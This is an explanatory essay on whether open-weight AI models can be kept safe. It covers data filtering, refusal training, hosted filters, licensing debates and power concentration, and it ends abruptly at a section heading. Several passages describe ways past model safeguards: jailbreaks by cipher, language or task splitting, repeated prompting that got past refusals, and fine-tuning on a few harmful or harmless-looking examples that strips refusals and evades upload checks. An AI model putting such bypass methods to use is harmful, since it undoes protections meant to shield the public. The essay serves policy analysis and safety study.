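# Can openly released general-purpose AI models be made safe, and do safeguards make them less safe?

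## What open release means and where a model's safeguards sit

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own machines and change it. DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are well-known examples. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through the developer's service.

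People disagree about whether a developer can release a capable model openly and keep it from doing serious harm. Some want limits on open release because anyone who has the weights can remove the protections. Critics reply that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model (one that can attempt almost any task given in text, code or images), and that trying to enforce safety gives power to a few firms and takes tools away from defenders. Much of this argument depends on where the protections are and who has access to them.

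### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A general-purpose model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass signals forward. The strength of each connection between units is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes how pre-training produces these weights. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the result is essentially a very large file of numbers.

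Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller set of examples, which changes the weights again. A medical company might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers use related techniques to shape how a model behaves. People rate its answers, and training adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of answers they rated well. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A model's tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same file as its knowledge of chemistry or French, and anyone who can download that file can train the model further.

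These models are often called "open source", usually wrongly. In software, the term implies that people can inspect, rebuild and reuse the whole thing. For AI, that would require the training code and information about the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information required by the standard definition. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it had no motive to find this. Some releases are fuller. A Swiss public consortium, for example, published its national model's weights, data and training code together.

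For safety, though, the weights matter most, because a person needs them to run and alter the model. Licence terms add little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade.

### Three places for a safeguard

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping people cause harm. A developer can put one in the training data, in the weights, or in the service around the model.

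The earliest safeguard is data filtering, in which the developer removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. A model trained without virology papers, for example, should be worse at helping someone work on a virus. Deciding what to remove is difficult. Bengio and colleagues cite the cost of sifting internet-scale text, the errors filters make, the number of languages involved, and the fact that whether a document is harmful often depends on who is reading it and why.

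Refusal training changes a model's weights to make it decline harmful requests, but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Users have found many ways around this, known as jailbreaks, such as writing the request in cipher, asking in a language the training data barely covered, or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Developers train against each trick they learn of, and attackers then look for new ones.

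The provider of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use, and ban accounts. These hosted safeguards sit outside the weights, so the provider can retune them without retraining the model. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many of them were catching harmless work, but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology.

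### One request, two routes

Suppose someone asks for working code that breaks into a hospital's patient records through a flaw in its software.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in 2026, is a fair example of how a closed service handles such a request. Under its own risk framework, OpenAI treated all three models as "High" capability for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and it fitted safeguards to each. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, summarised the layers. A fast classifier, a program that sorts text by topic, flags the conversation as concerning hacking. The main model has had refusal training and may decline. If clever wording gets an answer started, a further classifier on the two stronger models monitors the network's internal activity and can pause the output while a separate check determines whether it should continue. Another model, trained to apply OpenAI's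 policy, reviews the response and can block it. OpenAI can also act against the user's account.

The hospital's own security tester might send the same request word for word. Knowledge of software flaws is dual use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders, and no one can tell from the text of the request which the sender intends. OpenAI partly addresses this through trusted access, which reserves the most sensitive abilities for defenders it has vetted.

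When the request goes to a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, there is no account to ban and no provider reading the traffic. The developer may have published a filter with the model, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who runs the model can trivially switch the filter off. A company that hosts an open model for customers can add its own filters and bans, which will affect some users, but nobody has to use that company.

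The remaining safeguard is the model's refusals, which users can bypass or remove. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking ability of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally declined a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). AISI's testers got past this by asking again a few times (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). If repetition fails, a user can fine-tune the refusals away, and experiments since 2023 have shown that this takes very little retraining. Most people would not need to do it themselves, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models already fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

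Data filtering holds up better than any other safeguard after a model is downloaded. If the model never learned the dangerous material, the user has to find that material and train the model on it. Filtering is less reassuring for the hospital request, because a model that has learned to find and repair security flaws has already learned much of what an intruder needs. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely entangled with useful ones, and they give the example of offensive hacking and defensive security.

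### Why a release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models whose weights OpenAI published later that year, with more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies already downloaded.

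Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined user will find the file on another site or on somebody's disk. The developer also cannot monitor the copies. People modify them, merge them and share them across borders, and researchers have no central log from which to measure how much harm or good a release has done.

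Closed models also have a drawback, because a developer that can withdraw and repair a model has power over everyone who relies on it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, described such a case in July. A jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted American export controls, and the models returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic could not have made this repair to a published model, but customers would not have had to wait for the model's return.

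### What openness offers

AISI, which studies the risks of these models, counts that dependability among their benefits, because a provider cannot alter or retire a copy that someone else holds. Users can also run the model privately, so a clinic or law firm need not send its records to an outside company. They can adapt it to work that no large developer would take on. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease and is small enough to run on a farmer's phone without a signal.

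Open release also helps researchers, since some safety work requires the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Open models can help with security too. Hugging Face used one to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

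Open-weight models can also be cheaper to run, for attackers as well as other users. One long run of AISI's hacking tests cost about $85 on either of two closed Claude models. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI put the cost of the same run at $46 on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper runs did not always get as far. But on tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved every time, GLM-5.2 still cost less, at $6.12 a task against $15.17.

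### How far behind open models are

The missing safeguards in open models matter more when those models are close to closed ones in capability. AISI estimates that the best open models in mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, its internal estimate of the gap was six to ten months.

The two ends of the range come from different tests. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically minded novice to problems for someone with ten years in the field. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. The upper end comes from simulated networks that a model must break into by itself. In one of them, a 32-step attack on a corporate network of some 20 machines that AISI thinks would take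 a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was then less than seven months old. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence, because it has fewer networks than short tasks and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The networks also have no defenders, so neither test measures how a model would do against a well-guarded company.

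AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would reproduce the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. A later measurement suggests that they have come close. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. That put it six to seven months behind the leading closed models, which had by then reached 171. Epoch and AISI use different tests, and some of Epoch's scores rest on only a few tests, so the two figures are weak evidence of whether the gap grew between July and October.

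The gap in general ability looks similar, though the estimates vary more. In February, Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead. Epoch AI's general index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days on another index. On 3 December, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka's figures also cast some doubt on whether the gap is steadily closing. Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and several flagship open models since then have been further behind at release.

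All these measures count from a closed model's public release, so they leave out whatever laboratories are running privately. Public release dates are probably the right ones for judging safeguards, because they show roughly how long a provider's filters and bans can keep a given ability under supervision before a comparable model is available without them. This interval is currently about half a year. AISI calls it preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses.

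### A guarantee and a reduction

Nobody knows how to guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, whether it is open or closed. Some researchers are working on mathematical proofs that a network will meet a safety condition. Bengio and colleagues explain that these do not yet help much because they assume real use will resemble the test, have not been tried against many kinds of adversary, and do not scale to large models. Filters and refusals come with no proof. One project that invited the public to attack leading closed and open models gathered over 60,000 successful attempts. Closed weights can also leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable intruders.

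Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. If they are right, the most a developer can hope for with open weights is tamper resistance, which means making a safeguard so laborious to remove that fewer people manage it. AISI says that "no current approach guarantees safety" but that several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially in combination.

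Those two statements are compatible, and a lot of confusion comes from treating the first as a refutation of the second. A safeguard that takes an attacker three weeks and some expertise to defeat will not stop a government's hackers, but it may well stop most of the people who would otherwise have tried. The value of this depends on the harm. Fewer capable fraudsters means roughly less fraud. With an engineered pathogen, a single success could be a catastrophe, so a safeguard that deters nearly everyone lowers the odds but still leaves a risk that some people will find intolerable.

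A safeguard that lowers one risk may still not be worth having. A filter that blocks someone attacking the hospital may also block the hospital's security tester, and the attacker will probably be more willing than the tester to switch to a copy with the refusals removed.

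## The 2023 licensing proposal and Jeremy Howard's argument that enforcing safety would backfire

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out how governments might license the most capable AI models. Four days after the paper appeared that July, Jeremy Howard (2023) replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing could concentrate power severely enough to destroy the society it was meant to protect. Howard is a co-founder of fast.ai, which offers free courses and open-source software for machine learning. People still make much the same arguments about open-weight models, although the models have changed a good deal since.

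### What the licensing paper proposed

The paper's 24 authors were concerned with "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models capable enough that they could pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon and one that can evade human control. They did not think any 2023 model was that dangerous, but thought it prudent for regulators to assume the next generation could be.

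Safety rules usually cover particular uses of a product, such as software in a power station. The authors thought such rules would miss part of the danger, because a model can have unexpected abilities. Overall performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but some skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Safeguards also fail when users find ways around them. Models also spread. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. The next month a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though later research suggested that such imitations fall short of ChatGPT itself.

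Anderljung and colleagues wanted experts, companies and civil society to write safety standards, and regulators to have enough information about what developers were doing. They doubted that voluntary compliance would be enough. They suggested that a regulator could fine companies that broke the rules, or require a licence before a company released a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a medicine. The strictest option was to require a licence even to develop such a model, since it might be stolen before release. They pointed to American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. They also wrote that only the riskiest activities would justify licences, and that licensing the models that existed then could be excessive.

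The standards would tie a model's release to its test results. A model that showed no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. If a model was dangerous in some uses, the developer could release it with identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and close monitoring. A developer that could not control a severe risk should withhold the model and consider deleting it.

The 2023 proposal described open release as potentially "an important public good", but said it might be prudent to keep dangerous frontier abilities closed "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". It compared this to how security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has had time to fix it. It also called for developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, which nobody can do once the weights are published.

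Several of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and OpenAI lists it among its publications. These companies could afford a licence more easily than a new competitor could. The paper says that listing an author does not imply that the employer endorses it. A company with a commercial interest in a rule may still be right about the danger, but that interest is a reason to look closely at who would gain.

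### Howard's argument in five steps

Howard's essay began as a "red team" review, a search for weaknesses in the proposal. Two of the paper's authors gave him drafts, and a third, Yonadav Shavit, helped him strengthen his criticism.

He considers two futures. In one, AI levels off as a useful but limited technology, and licensing turns out to be unnecessary and a little harmful, which he thinks people could live with. His argument is about the other, in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. It goes roughly like this:

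1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that people will never use it for harm.
2. The only way to ensure that people do not misuse a model is therefore to deny them direct access and give them a narrow service instead, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.
3. Anyone who has the full model, such as the developer's own staff, has far more power than people who can use only the service.
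4. The restriction will leak. Thieves will copy the weights, and rich companies and governments will train models of their own.
5. The powerful and the unscrupulous therefore end up with full access while most people have none, and society is less able to protect itself.

Howard would rather give everyone the full model. He expects most people to use it to create and protect, and he thinks security experts and biologists with full access would find and counter threats faster than a few people inside a company. He connects this with the Enlightenment, when societies began to trust ordinary people with education and the vote. He cites open-source software, which runs most of the internet, as evidence that wide sharing can work.

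### "No guarantee" and "no useful reduction"

The first step is true, and hardly anyone disputes it. The second follows only if the aim is to guarantee safety. Howard had some excuse for reading the proposal that way, because "Frontier AI Regulation" refers to the need to "ensure" that frontier models serve the public interest. But most of its measures are meant to lower risk. It describes testing as a way to reduce the chance of releasing a model with unknown dangers, and accepts that safeguards will sometimes fail.

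Howard's first step also creates a problem for his second. A chatbot that can write code, explain chemistry and draft letters is still a general-purpose tool, even if its users have no access to the weights. If nobody can guarantee that such a tool is harmless, there is no guarantee for a restricted service either, as jailbreaks have shown. Restriction can only make misuse harder, so its defenders have to show how much harder, and its critics have to show that the gain is too small to justify the drawbacks.

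Howard's argument about open models is stronger. He points out that a developer could train an open model in the same way as an approved closed one, on the same data, and still be unable to offer the same assurance, because anyone could fine-tune it afterwards. As long as no safeguard survives fine-tuning, a rule that keeps a dangerous model closed until someone shows that release is safe would amount to a ban on releasing it. Those who proposed licensing would probably accept this for the most dangerous models. Their scheme adds no restriction on releasing models without severe risks, so much depends on where the regulator draws the line, and they admitted that they did not know where to draw it. One option they discussed was to exempt models trained with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but someone could take an open model from just below that threshold and train it further. They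 therefore suggested that models somewhat below the threshold might also need minimal rules on open release, and Howard worries about this kind of gradual expansion.

### Pens, computers and systems that act

Howard compares models to pens and computers both to support his first step and to argue that governments should leave developers alone. He describes a model as a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns numbers. It can do nothing until somebody connects it to a system that acts, so in his view developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity". People are allowed to build computers or make paper without showing that nobody will misuse them, and he thinks the same should apply to building models.

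The description is accurate, but it matters less than it did in 2023. Users now routinely connect models to software that lets the models run programs, read the results and decide what to try next, as models did in AISI's simulated attacks. A pen doesn't help a blackmailer decide what to write, but a model with a few tools can supply skill that its user lacks and keep working while the user is asleep.

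None of this means a model can be guaranteed safe. If anything, a system that chooses its own steps is harder to vouch for than a pen. But the same points weaken the argument that development should be free of rules because harm begins only with use. The licensing paper notes that developers often use models internally and test them on a small scale before public release, so development and use overlap. Governments also regulate the possession of some things that are harmless until somebody uses them. American law, for example, requires most people who hold a dangerous pathogen, even in a sealed vial, to register and submit to inspection.

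Howard could fairly answer that few people have a legitimate use for such a vial, whereas a general-purpose model helps with homework, medicine and the defence of computer networks. Restricting the model would therefore deprive people of far more. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence before restricting a model, but it doesn't show that a restriction could never be justified.

### Regulating use

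Howard proposes instead to "regulate usage, not development". He would hold people responsible for crimes they commit using a model, but generally not the tool's maker, unless the maker was negligent or contributed directly. Uses in high-risk fields such as medicine would face safety rules. Anyone connecting an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need an audit first. Developers might also have to publish information about how they built a model, similar to a food label.

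Howard would also protect the places where misuse turns into harm. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, for example, he would secure the printers, which is a big job but a smaller one than controlling the world's computers. The licensing paper partly agrees, recommending that companies that make DNA to order screen for worrying sequences, as a complement to rules on models.

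The two sides disagree about what to do about people whom liability does not deter. Liability can deter a hospital from misusing an AI system because the hospital has an address, an insurer and a reputation, but an extortion gang abroad has none of these. The licensing paper notes that criminals and hostile governments are much harder to regulate than companies. Liability also applies only after harm has occurred, which is tolerable for fraud but much less so for an epidemic.

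Howard thought there was time to wait and learn. He cited a forecast that put the chance of "transformative" general AI by 2043 below 1%, but progress since 2023 has made that figure very hard to rely on. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a different case for waiting in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). He expects open models to cause some damage and governments to then react quickly. He argues that AI should make an anthrax attack twice as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly, and that the smaller attack would be warning enough. He acknowledges that this argument is weak where such attacks are so rare that the smaller one might never happen before AI reaches the more dangerous level.

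### Theft, rivals and delay

In the fourth step of his argument, Howard predicted that capable models would spread, and that prediction has held up well. He estimated that training a model like GPT-4 cost around $100 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. Many could afford even a billion-dollar model. By 2026, several companies had published the weights of models that were only months behind the best closed models.

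They got there mainly by training their own models. The LLaMA leak is a poor guide to how easily someone could steal a closely held model, because Meta had already given the weights to many outsiders. Howard also expected volunteers to pool their gaming computers to train powerful models, which would make any limit on computing power unenforceable without surveillance of home machines. But the open models near the frontier have come from well-funded companies with large data centres, which governments can find much more easily than home machines.

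Howard argues that control is pointless because models spread anyway, but a restriction that delays their spread by six months still gives six months of protection. Astral Codex Ten estimates that closed models have led open ones by about six months for several years, which fits AISI's measurements for hacking. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", much as AISI calls it preparation time. Like Howard, Toner doesn't think dangerous models can be kept from criminals permanently, but she still considers the delay useful. The licensing paper's comparison with software flaws also relies on a temporary delay, since a flaw is kept secret only until the fix is ready.

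It is unclear how much delay a licence would add. The present gap arose mostly because leading models are expensive and their developers choose to sell access. A licence also binds only the companies within a government's reach. An American ban on open release would remove the best American open model, but anyone outside the ban's reach could still get the stronger Chinese one. The licensing paper raised the concern that companies might move abroad to escape the rules. It suggested applying the rules to any model offered to people in a country, wherever the developer was based, but this would work better for a paid service than for a file that anyone can copy.

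A delay also does little good unless people use the time to prepare. It does not help if defenders cannot get access to the closed model, or if a hospital takes two years to update its software. Neither Howard nor the licensing paper discusses in much detail how people would use the time.

### When the model cannot see the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, are similarly suspicious of model safeguards, but for a different reason. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) focuses on what information is available to a model. Its example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to look at an attachment, and an honest colleague could send exactly the same words. The harm is in the attachment, which is not part of the model's input. To make sure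 that a model never writes a phishing email, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

The model helps the criminal here without being jailbroken or breaking any of its rules. The authors add that most of the questions a bioterrorist would need answered are ordinary questions about laboratory work, and that a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Research on vaccine hesitancy found that true but misleading posts did about fifty times as much damage as false ones.

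Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be placed where the harm would occur. Email providers, for example, can scan attachments and block known malicious links regardless of who or what wrote the message. They still see a use for refusal training. They think a model should always refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful in any context. They also think it is reasonable for a model to refuse to make any nude images in order to prevent fake ones of real people, but that refusing to write any email would be absurd. So even by their reasoning, a blunt safeguard can be worth having when honest users lose little by it.

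Their argument supports open release less than it first appears to. They see a real advantage in closed models, because a provider can review hundreds of requests from one account and notice a pattern that isn't visible in any single request. They also argued for judging each release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing tools. In 2024 they considered this risk low for finding software flaws and substantial for fake intimate images. The judgement about software flaws needs revisiting now that open models can carry out long attacks in AISI's simulations.

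The phishing example also depends on the model doing only a small part of the job. When a criminal has a model run the whole operation, from writing the email to building the fake login page and collecting the passwords, the model has the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say it lacks. The criminal can hide that context again by dividing the work among several models, but this takes some planning and loses some of the convenience of using an agent.

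### The 2026 restatement

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) revived the backfire argument in April, with more attention to poorer countries. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, claims that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will keep using AI, some through unofficial channels and others through suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulators. He also argues that countries without their own data centres will depend more heavily on foreign companies, and that AI use will become harder for auditors to examine.

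The dependence is easy to believe because, by a count Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions and 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. A ministry in one of the other countries cannot train a leading model, but it can adapt a small open one to its own language and run it on an ordinary server.

Gomes has weaker evidence that risk moves elsewhere. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 security leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden public AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not how many gave up, and neither involves a restriction on open weights. Gomes says that restrictions are not always counterproductive and that licences or export controls can reduce real risks. His claim covers only restrictions without a supervised alternative,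 which is narrower than his title suggests.

He would rather build controls into the chips instead. New AI chips would log large training runs, check in periodically with an oversight body, and lose some of their capability if they failed to do so. He acknowledges that old chips would stay in use for years and that governments could abuse the controls. He answers critics that door locks do not stop every burglar but are still worth having. This is a fair answer, and defenders of refusals, filters and licences could give it too.

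Gomes's plan also seems inconsistent with his argument for openness. One of his rules would tie the most capable models to approved installations so that nobody could copy them without permission, and it is hard to see how a developer could publish such a model's weights for anyone to download. Howard, who agrees with much of Gomes's diagnosis, regards surveillance built into chips as part of the danger.

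### A backfire argument about timing

People sometimes confuse Howard's argument with another argument against AI safety, put forward by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne in *AI Safety* (2024). They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She has climbed four feet and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her fall from higher up, so a kind onlooker should refuse. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail disastrously at some point and keeps growing more powerful, a safety measure that postpones the first failure makes that failure worse.

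Howard fears that safety rules will give a few people too much power, whereas Cappelen and colleagues fear that safety measures will work for a while. Their argument doesn't depend on who holds the weights, so it would apply equally if every model were open or every model were closed.

The argument needs strong assumptions. One is that failure is certain, which anyone who thinks safety can improve faster than danger will deny. The authors reply that safety depends on fallible people and that near-perfection gets harder with each step. This makes certain failure more plausible but doesn't establish it. The argument also counts the harm from the first failure and may neglect later ones. The authors discuss a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack larger. They agree that total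 harm matters in such cases, but think AI differs because no one can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless. People may also learn from small failures, as Alexander hopes, but they could learn many of the same lessons from tests that harm no one.

### Weighing attackers against defenders

Finally, Howard argues that restricting models weakens society's defences more than it hinders the people who threaten society. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe a similar "misuse-use tradeoff" in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They warn that restrictions on harmful uses of AI usually hinder good ones as well, though they think restrictions on some abilities are justified. Howard's claim could be true of one safeguard and false of another, and a simple calculation helps to show why.

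Suppose that attackers using a model do harm A, and that defenders using it avert harm D. A safeguard cuts the attackers' use by a share a and the defenders' use by a share d. If harm and protection rise and fall with use, the safeguard prevents a × A of harm and gives up d × D of protection. This can be called the net-effect test. The safeguard helps when

a × A > d × D.

In an example with invented numbers, A is 100, D is 60, and the safeguard blocks a fifth of the defenders' use, so d is 0.2. The lost protection is 0.2 × 60, or 12. If the safeguard also stops 60% of the attackers' use, it prevents 60 units of harm, and people are 48 units better off.

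Now suppose that attackers can download another model that is about as good and has no working refusals. Most of them switch, so the safeguard cuts their use by only 5%. It prevents 5 units of harm but still removes 12 units of protection, leaving people 7 units worse off. To break even, it would have to cut attackers' use by 12%. An unchanged safeguard could therefore go from useful to harmful because somebody else released a model.

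The example also assumes that defenders switch less readily than attackers. That is plausible for a company whose rules forbid unapproved software, or for a security team in an emergency, as Hugging Face's staff found during an intrusion in 2026. A company would lose less if it had an open model ready in advance or trusted access to a closed one. Both reduce d without helping attackers, so it may be better to improve the exception for defenders in a safeguard that fails the test than to abolish the safeguard.

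Nobody knows the true values of A and D, and it is hard to count attacks that did not happen. Harm may also not be proportional to use. If a safeguard deters the least skilled 60% of attackers, it may prevent much less than 60% of the harm, because the skilled ones continue. An average can also obscure a small chance of a catastrophe, which many people would give up a lot to avoid. The test also leaves out everyone who is neither attacking nor defending, such as a biology student whose harmless question is refused.

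### Concentration of power

The largest omission from any count of attacks prevented is the concentration of power, which Howard cares about most. A safeguard could prevent far more harm than it causes this year and still help a handful of companies gain a lasting hold over everyone else.

Howard gives several reasons to expect such a hold. People with the weights can study and modify the model in ways that customers cannot, and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. A company whose model mediates most of what people read and write could shape their opinions. A licensing board would decide who may compete, and the companies it regulates would have a strong incentive to influence it. Howard thinks the board could become the most powerful group in the world.

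He accuses the licensing paper of failing to address this. The revised version does mention the problem briefly. Anderljung and colleagues list centralisation of power, abuse by governments and capture of the regulator by industry among the possible side effects. They propose government support for access to low-risk systems and powers to stop companies from abusing a dominant position. These ideas are sensible, but the paper leaves their details to others, while it describes the licences at length.

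There is some tension between Howard's third and fourth steps. If models leak as easily as he says, the companies cannot keep their monopoly for long, and a restriction that did preserve it would also keep most criminals out. In his worst case, governments, large companies and organised crime get the full model and law-abiding people do not. That could happen, but only if a leaked model reached criminals and hardly anyone else. Criminals and law-abiding people now get capable open models at the same time, at least where the law allows people to download them.

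The power gap also depends on how much the public version leaves out. A company gains a modest advantage if its service refuses questions about virology but answers nearly everything else, and a much larger one if it withholds its best model completely. Howard objected to something close to such withholding in a June 2026 post, which Willison (2026) reproduces. He complained that Anthropic, which he described as the top laboratory, allowed itself to use its best model for research on still better models while obstructing others who tried to do the same. He suggested that any laboratory that wants to slow things down should give everyone else access to its best model and not use it for that research itself.

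Publishing weights only partly closes this gap. It lets a university or small firm use and modify a strong model, but does not give them the means to train the next one. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. The companies and governments that own those machines will decide which models are created and can be published, with or without a licensing law.

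## Llama 2 and GPT-3.5: how little retraining undoes a model's refusals

Howard argued in July 2023 that a developer cannot vouch for an open model, because anyone can fine-tune it afterwards. That October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a model's refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, then the basic model behind ChatGPT, on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and undid most of its refusals. Meta's Llama 2 was also vulnerable.

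### Ten examples

The researchers chose one open model and one closed model. They used a small version of Llama 2, with about 7 billion weights, which anyone could download. GPT-3.5 Turbo was closed, but OpenAI had recently begun to sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploaded examples, OpenAI trained a private copy of the model on them, and the customer could use that copy without seeing its weights.

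To measure refusals, the team wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies forbade, such as malware and fraud. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the team counted how many got the worst grade. None of the test requests appeared in the training examples.

Before retraining, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers rated most harmful to 1.8% of harmful test requests, and Llama 2 to 0.3%. After training on ten examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the rates rose to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50% for Llama 2. With a hundred examples, they were 91.8% and 80%. OpenAI and Meta had used thousands or even millions of examples to make these models safe.

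OpenAI's checks on uploaded data didn't stop any of this. The researchers wrote a second set of ten examples with no harmful content, which got past every filter they tried. After retraining on these examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers that received the worst grade for as many as 87.3% of the requests. The researchers told OpenAI before publishing, and OpenAI may have changed its checks afterwards.

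*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that other researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, and that another team did the same to a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are now long out of date, and neither could have helped a criminal nearly as much as a 2026 model can. But the weakness has lasted. In November 2026, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) still started from the premise that a small amount of fine-tuning strips refusals from an open model.

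### Weakening refusals by accident

Most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in its refusals. They want it to write in a house style or answer questions about their products. Qi and colleagues imitated such customers by training both models on popular public collections of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-grade answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with one collection and from 4.5% to 23.9% with another. Llama 2 started below 1% and ended between 12% and 19%. (The starting rates differ a little from those in the first experiment because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions.)

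They suggest two possible causes. New training may overwrite some of what the model learned earlier, or helpfulness and caution may conflict, so that training for one erodes the other. A later result counts against a third explanation, that the models stopped refusing because the new examples contained no refusals. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 models on 1,000 exchanges that they had filtered to keep only safe answers, many of them outright refusals. The share of requests about biological weapons that the largest model complied with still rose from 3% to 77%.

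The direction of the effect is much better established than the exact percentages. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 saved versions of fine-tuned models and found that safety scores varied from run to run. The size of the effect also depends on how carefully someone chooses the training settings.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that adapts a model into a tutor for high-school students. The company may assume that the original refusals still hold and never retest them. Even if it does retest them, a test made up mostly of violent requests might miss the problem, because refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were more fragile than the others. This weakening can happen without an attacker, and to any fine-tuned model, open or closed.

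### Why refusals come off so easily

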